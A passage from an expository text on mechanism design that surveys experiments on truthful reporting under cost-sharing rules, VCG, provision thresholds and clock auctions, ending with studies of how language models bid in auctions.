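$$v(D) = \log p(T \mid D) - \log p(T)$$

This is how much the data raise the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the test results. Suppose a firm's data suggest that 30 per cent of parts are faulty. If it submits altered data that lead the model to predict a different rate, it should expect a lower score:

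| Predicted share of faulty parts | Expected log probability per part |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.76 |
| 30% | −0.61 |
| 50% | −0.69 |

Submitting the same data three times also lowers the expected score, because it makes the model too confident. The test set must stay hidden, because a member that knew its contents could discard any data that didn't match them.

If each member's reward depended only on the score of its own data, honesty would be best whatever the others submitted. But two hospitals with identical data would both get the full reward, even though the second added nothing new. Sim and colleagues therefore apply Shapley's formula to the value that each member's data add, rather than to costs. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but it is guaranteed to be best for a member only if the others are honest too. Members must also agree on the statistical model, and the test data must fit it.

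In the main experiments, one of three members tried five kinds of manipulation, including submitting half its data, mislabelling some of it and submitting it three times. The data included heart-disease records and power-plant measurements. Honesty earned the highest average reward in every case. But when the researchers added enough noise to the test set, withholding data or submitting noisy data sometimes scored better than honesty.

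A limited budget weakens the incentive. When the researchers capped the reward, honest data and tripled data both reached the cap, so honesty no longer earned more. A mediator can scale rewards down instead, but the proof holds only if it fixes the scale in advance, because members could otherwise influence the scale through their submissions. Without a hidden test set, the mediator can test each member's data on data held out from the other members. It must not test on the member's own data, because the member could then tailor one part to predict the other.

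Members in this scheme hand their data to a trusted mediator, a step that federated learning is designed to avoid. The scheme also rewards data that members already have, without accounting for what the data cost to collect. A group that divides up new work would have to combine such a test with a rule for paying members. In the earlier example, the member that received 9 for processing a batch at a cost of 6 would still gain 6 by faking the batch, unless it expected to lose at least that much when the coordinator tested the result.

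## Do participants tell the truth when it pays them to?

A member may not notice that a rule makes honesty their best choice. To test whether people report truthfully under such a rule, economists assign each laboratory subject a private valuation. If the group buys the good, the experimenter pays the subject that amount in real money, minus the subject's share of the cost. Because the experimenter knows every valuation, they can count the false reports.

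### Equal shares against voluntary offers

Gailmard and Palfrey (2005), in *An experimental comparison of collective choice procedures for excludable public goods*, compared the equal-share rule with two rules that exclude nobody. Groups of three students could buy a good for 102. Each student rolled a die to determine their valuation, which was 29, 45 or 90, and the experimenters formed new groups after each of the ten rounds.

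Under the equal-share rule, a subject could offer to pay nothing, up to a third of the cost (34) or up to half (51). An honest subject would offer nothing with a valuation of 29, up to a third with 45 and up to half with 90. Subjects made these honest choices 85, 84 and 86 per cent of the time, respectively. Someone choosing at random would have done so a third of the time.

Most of the mistakes cost subjects little. A subject with a valuation of 90 who offers a third instead of half loses the good only if one partner offers half and the other offers nothing. Subjects with that valuation made this mistake 14 per cent of the time. They never made an offer of zero, which would always have left them without the good.

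Under the other two rules, subjects could offer any whole number up to 102, and everyone got the good if the offers covered the cost. One rule refunded any excess in proportion to the offers, which results in the same proportional sharing that rewarded Firm 1 for reporting 30 instead of 70. The other rule did not refund the excess.

Subjects did understate their valuations under these rules. With rebates, the median offers were 22, 35 and 55 for valuations of 29, 45 and 90. Without rebates, they were 20, 30 and 49. But the version with rebates still captured the largest share of the possible gain:

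| Valuations in the group | Possible gain | Equal shares | Offers with rebates | Offers without rebates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | 33 | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 29, 45, 90 | 62 | 19% | 60% | 40% |
| 45, 45, 90 | 78 | 100% | 91% | 86% |
| 29, 90, 90 | 107 | 73% | 92% | 81% |
| All groups | | 68% | 84% | 69% |

(The last column counts the excess payments as a gain to whoever receives them. If they are a loss, this rule does worse than equal shares.)

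The second row explains much of the difference. If everyone is honest under the equal-share rule, the member with a valuation of 29 refuses to pay 34, the next refuses to pay 51 and the last refuses to pay 102. But the median offers with rebates add up to 112, so the group buys the good, and the members pay about 20, 32 and 50.

If everyone had been honest, the equal-share rule's score would have fallen from 68 to about 65 per cent. In a group with valuations of 29, 45 and 90, the member with the valuation of 29 wrongly offered to pay a third of the cost and lost 5, but the offer led to a purchase that gained the group 62.

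The experiment tested the equal-share rule in conditions close to its worst case, because all three valuations lay just below a price the rule might charge. Gailmard and Palfrey also expect the rule to do relatively better in large groups, where a low offer is less likely to prevent the purchase.

### False reports under a truthful rule

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule makes the efficient decision if everyone is honest, but experimental subjects have often misreported. *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* (Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, 2000) tested the rule on groups of 5 and 10 people who had heard it explained. Fewer than 10 per cent of their reports were truthful, according to a later summary in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (Homma, Wakayama and colleagues, 2017). Attiyeh and colleagues found that the false reports cost far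 more than they had expected, but did not determine the cause.

Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggested that subjects misreport because, in any particular situation, some other reports do as well as the truth, although none ever does better under this rule. In the four-firm example, Firm 1 pays 15 for the model whether it reports 15, 70 or 500, and Firm 2 gets the model free even if it reports zero. A subject in Firm 2's position could misreport for many rounds without losing anything, and so would learn nothing from experience.

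Giving each subject a variety of valuations during the experiment brought reports closer to the truth. Homma and colleagues report that handing out detailed tables of what each report would earn raised the share of truthful reports from 16 to 47 per cent, though more than half of the reports were still false even with the tables.

Homma and colleagues gave students payoff tables but did not explain the rule. They put the students in pairs, with valuations of 9 and 13 for a project that cost 20. Over 20 rounds with changing partners, students who saw only their own payoffs made a best choice 86 per cent of the time.

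That figure includes lies that did not affect the subject's own earnings. The first subject always earned the same by reporting 8 or 9, and the second by reporting 12 or 13. Reporting 8 instead of 9, however, raised the partner's bill by 1. Subjects reported their exact valuation only 37 per cent of the time.

The pairs went ahead with the worthwhile project in at least 371 of 400 cases, but they gained little from it. Each member owed 10 for the project, and the second owed at least 1 more for overriding the first. With honest reports, the first member lost 1 and the second gained 2, so together they gained 1 of a possible 2. If the first member reported 8, the pair gained nothing overall.

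Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom (2003) point out in *Secure Implementation Experiments* that almost all truthful rules also have equilibria in which members lie, because a lie may not reduce a member's payoff given what the others do. Under a few rules, all such equilibria lead to the same outcome as telling the truth. Homma and colleagues describe an experiment in which subjects chose their best strategy significantly more often under one of these rules than under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule for yes-or-no projects.

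The equal-share rule has the same weakness. If two of Gailmard and Palfrey's subjects both offered nothing, the third could not gain by being honest. But most subjects were honest anyway, so a rule with bad equilibria can still work. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule doesn't always perform badly either. Homma and colleagues cite a 2006 study by P. J. Healy in which groups of five chose how much of a good to buy, and Vickrey-Clarke-Groves was the most efficient of the five rules compared.

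Members might also coordinate their lies, as Firms 1 and 2 could in the earlier example. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025) tested this with groups whose members knew each other's preferences and in which one subgroup had a simple way to manipulate the result together. There was little sign of the subgroup doing so unless its members could communicate. Firms negotiating a joint project can normally talk to each other, so the results without communication may understate the risk of manipulation.

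People also misreport when the stakes are much higher. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, cite a study of the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns American medical graduates to hospitals. The program's rule makes it safe for applicants to rank hospitals honestly, but some still submit rankings that don't match their preferences.

### What people offer when they can get a refund

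In theory, a provision threshold with refunds doesn't ensure truthful offers, because a member's offer affects what that member pays. Rondeau, Schulze and Poe (1999), in *Voluntary revelation of the demand for public goods*, measured what share of their valuations people offered. Students at Cornell University got all their money back if the offers didn't cover the cost, and a proportional rebate of any excess if they did. Everyone benefited from a successful purchase.

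| Group size | What subjects knew | Total offers as a share of total valuations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (three groups) | Group size | 67% |
| 50 | Group size | 107% |
| 45 | Group size and cost | 96% |
| 45 | Group size | 95% |
| 45 | Cost | 113% |

The large groups offered about as much as the good was worth to them, even though far less would have been enough. The group of 45 that knew both numbers needed only $1 from each member, but just seven subjects offered exactly that.

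The totals were accurate because large errors cancelled out. In the group of 45 whose members knew only the group's size, subjects offered an average of 103 per cent of their valuation, but the standard deviation was 84 percentage points. A coordinator could use such offers to decide whether to buy, but they would be almost useless for judging what each member can afford to pay.

It is also unclear how much of the difference was due to group size. The small groups were volunteers playing the first round of a repeated game for a quarter of the stakes, while the large groups were whole classes making a single decision. Rondeau and colleagues point out these differences but still think group size was the main cause. Earlier experiments with 5 to 12 people had found first-round offers of between 40 and 85 per cent of valuations, although not all of those experiments used refunds or rebates.

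Offers also depend on what members know about each other. Homma and colleagues tested a provision threshold with refunds but no rebates on pairs in which one subject valued the good at 9 and the other at 13. When both subjects could see both sets of payoffs, they bought the good in 316 of 400 cases, usually by offering 8 and 12. When they could see only their own payoffs, they bought it in 103. This supports Bagnoli and Lipman's warning that private information may lead people to contribute too little.

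An earlier experiment by Melanie Marks and Rachel Croson found no such effect. Homma and colleagues report that its groups of five made the efficient decision 48 per cent of the time with full information and 54 per cent without it. Marks and Croson explained the rule to their subjects instead of giving them payoff tables, which may be why the two experiments had different results.

Other rules also depend on members finding an equilibrium. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, studied rules that ask how much of a good each member wants, and in two cases also ask for a prediction of the total. In theory, members settle on the efficient amount and on Lindahl's personal prices. Groups of three had 40 rounds to get there. In the last ten rounds, the results were:

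| Rule | Share of possible gain, before budget imbalances | Subjects worse off than without the scheme | Average budget imbalance (possible gain: 243) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 41% | 28% | 0 |
| Kim | 77% | 6% | 43 |
| Chen | 78% | 43% | 947 |

Chen's rule got closest to equilibrium, but its penalties were so heavy that the imbalance was almost four times the total possible gain. None of the rules reached Lindahl's prices. Joint training schemes such as Alkarmi and colleagues' may therefore have trouble dividing the cost well, because that also depends on members' proposals reaching an equilibrium, and members may not have 40 rounds in which to practise.

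### Asking for a yes or a no

A coordinator can make honesty easier by asking a simpler question. Rondeau and colleagues mention an experiment from their own research programme in which 100 people could contribute a fixed sum or nothing. On average, people contributed if they valued the good at more than that sum, but not if they valued it at less. A fixed fee for access gives people the same choice, except that those who refuse to pay don't get access.

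In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li offered a formal explanation for why some truthful rules are easier to follow than others. A rule is *obviously strategy-proof* if a member can see that honesty is best without working through what the others might do. More exactly, at any point where the member could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of sticking to it must be at least as good as the best result of departing.

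Vickrey's sealed-bid auction fails this test. Suppose Firm 2, which values a model at 50, is bidding against one rival. If it bids 50, at worst it loses the auction and gains nothing. If it bids 60, at best the rival bids almost nothing and Firm 2 gains nearly 50. To see that 60 is a mistake, Firm 2 has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. The results differ only if the rival bids between 50 and 60, in which case a bid of 60 wins the model but Firm 2 pays more than its value of 50.

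In a *clock auction*, the price rises from zero, and each bidder stays in or leaves. The last bidder remaining wins and pays the price at which the last rival left. At a price of 30, Firm 2 gets zero if it leaves and can't do worse by staying, because it can still leave at 50. Above 50, leaving still gives it zero, while staying gives it zero or a loss. The honest choice is obvious at every price, though both auctions produce the same winner and payment if everyone bids honestly.

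An access fee passes the same test if the coordinator fixes it in advance and asks each firm to accept or refuse. The equal-share rule also passes if the coordinator makes its offers one at a time. Firm 1 can safely accept 30, because it can still refuse if the price rises above 70. If the coordinator instead asks for sealed valuations and works through the offers itself, the rule is still truthful, but not obviously so. Firm 1 might get nothing if it reports honestly, and might get the model for 30 if it reports a lower value. The fixed work requirement for joint training also passes when the coordinator makes its offers one at a time.

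Human bidders do make smaller errors with a clock. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, combined results from Li and a later study on a common scale. They measured how far bids were from the bidder's true valuation, as a percentage of the average valuation:

| Auction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Sealed bid | 9.3% |
| Clock, others' exits hidden | 5.8% |
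| Clock, others' exits visible | 3.5% |

Shah and colleagues reconstructed these figures from published averages, without the original bids. The figures are quite uncertain, particularly in the middle row, where the error could be from about 2 to 10 per cent.

Li's idea has become a "gold standard" for simplicity in mechanism design, according to *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025). But it may explain only part of the improvement. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses auctions that show bidders a clock but keep sealed-bid rules. The clock display doesn't make honesty more obvious in Li's sense, yet it removes about half of the gap in errors between an ordinary sealed-bid auction and a clock auction in which bidders see rivals leave. The paper attributes this half to bidders comparing a choice with nearby alternatives,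 and the other half to what they learn from watching rivals leave.

A group that has to collect sealed reports could therefore still reduce errors by showing members a rising price and asking where they would stop.

### Language models as bidders

Some firms may let AI agents make their reports, so researchers have begun to test how language models bid. Zhu and colleagues tested four models from 2024 or 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B) in auctions with three bidders and private valuations between $0 and $49. Each model bid in Vickrey's sealed-bid auction and in a clock auction where bidders couldn't see when others dropped out.

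| Model | Average bid minus valuation, sealed | Average bid minus valuation, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models did better with the clock, and most of the very large errors disappeared. The models couldn't see when their rivals left, so they can't have learned from those exits.

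Explanations also helped the models, as they did Mori and Kawagoe's human subjects. A prompt that laid out the possible payoffs roughly halved the models' errors. Telling the models to think about their opponents' beliefs or plan several steps ahead made them perform worse overall. When the bids improved, the reasoning in the models' short written plans did not, so a coordinator who read only the plans would have missed the improvement.

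Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes. In an additional test, more capable models were already close to truthful, so a simpler format could make them only slightly more truthful.

Shah and colleagues found a similar difference between models. In sealed-bid second-price auctions with independent valuations, the average error was 8.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 9.7 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 55 for the small Llama-3-8B. It was about 5.6 per cent for people and 0.2 per cent for GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025. In the clock auction, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy instead of answering price by price, so the researchers recorded no bids for it.

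The models erred differently from people. In one earlier experiment, people bid above their valuation 67 per cent of the time and below it 6 per cent, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid too low. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to have difficulty with the same auction formats as people. Shah and colleagues suggest using such models to compare formats before testing those formats on people, but not to predict the size or direction of people's errors.

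GPT-5-mini was just as precise when bidding its true valuation wasn't the best strategy. In a three-bidder version of the first-price auction described earlier, each bidder should bid two thirds of its valuation, and GPT-5-mini's bids were within 0.1 per cent of this on average. Neither study had models share the cost of a common good. But if such models were as skilful there, they would report honestly under a truthful rule and understate their valuations by a carefully calculated amount under proportional shares.
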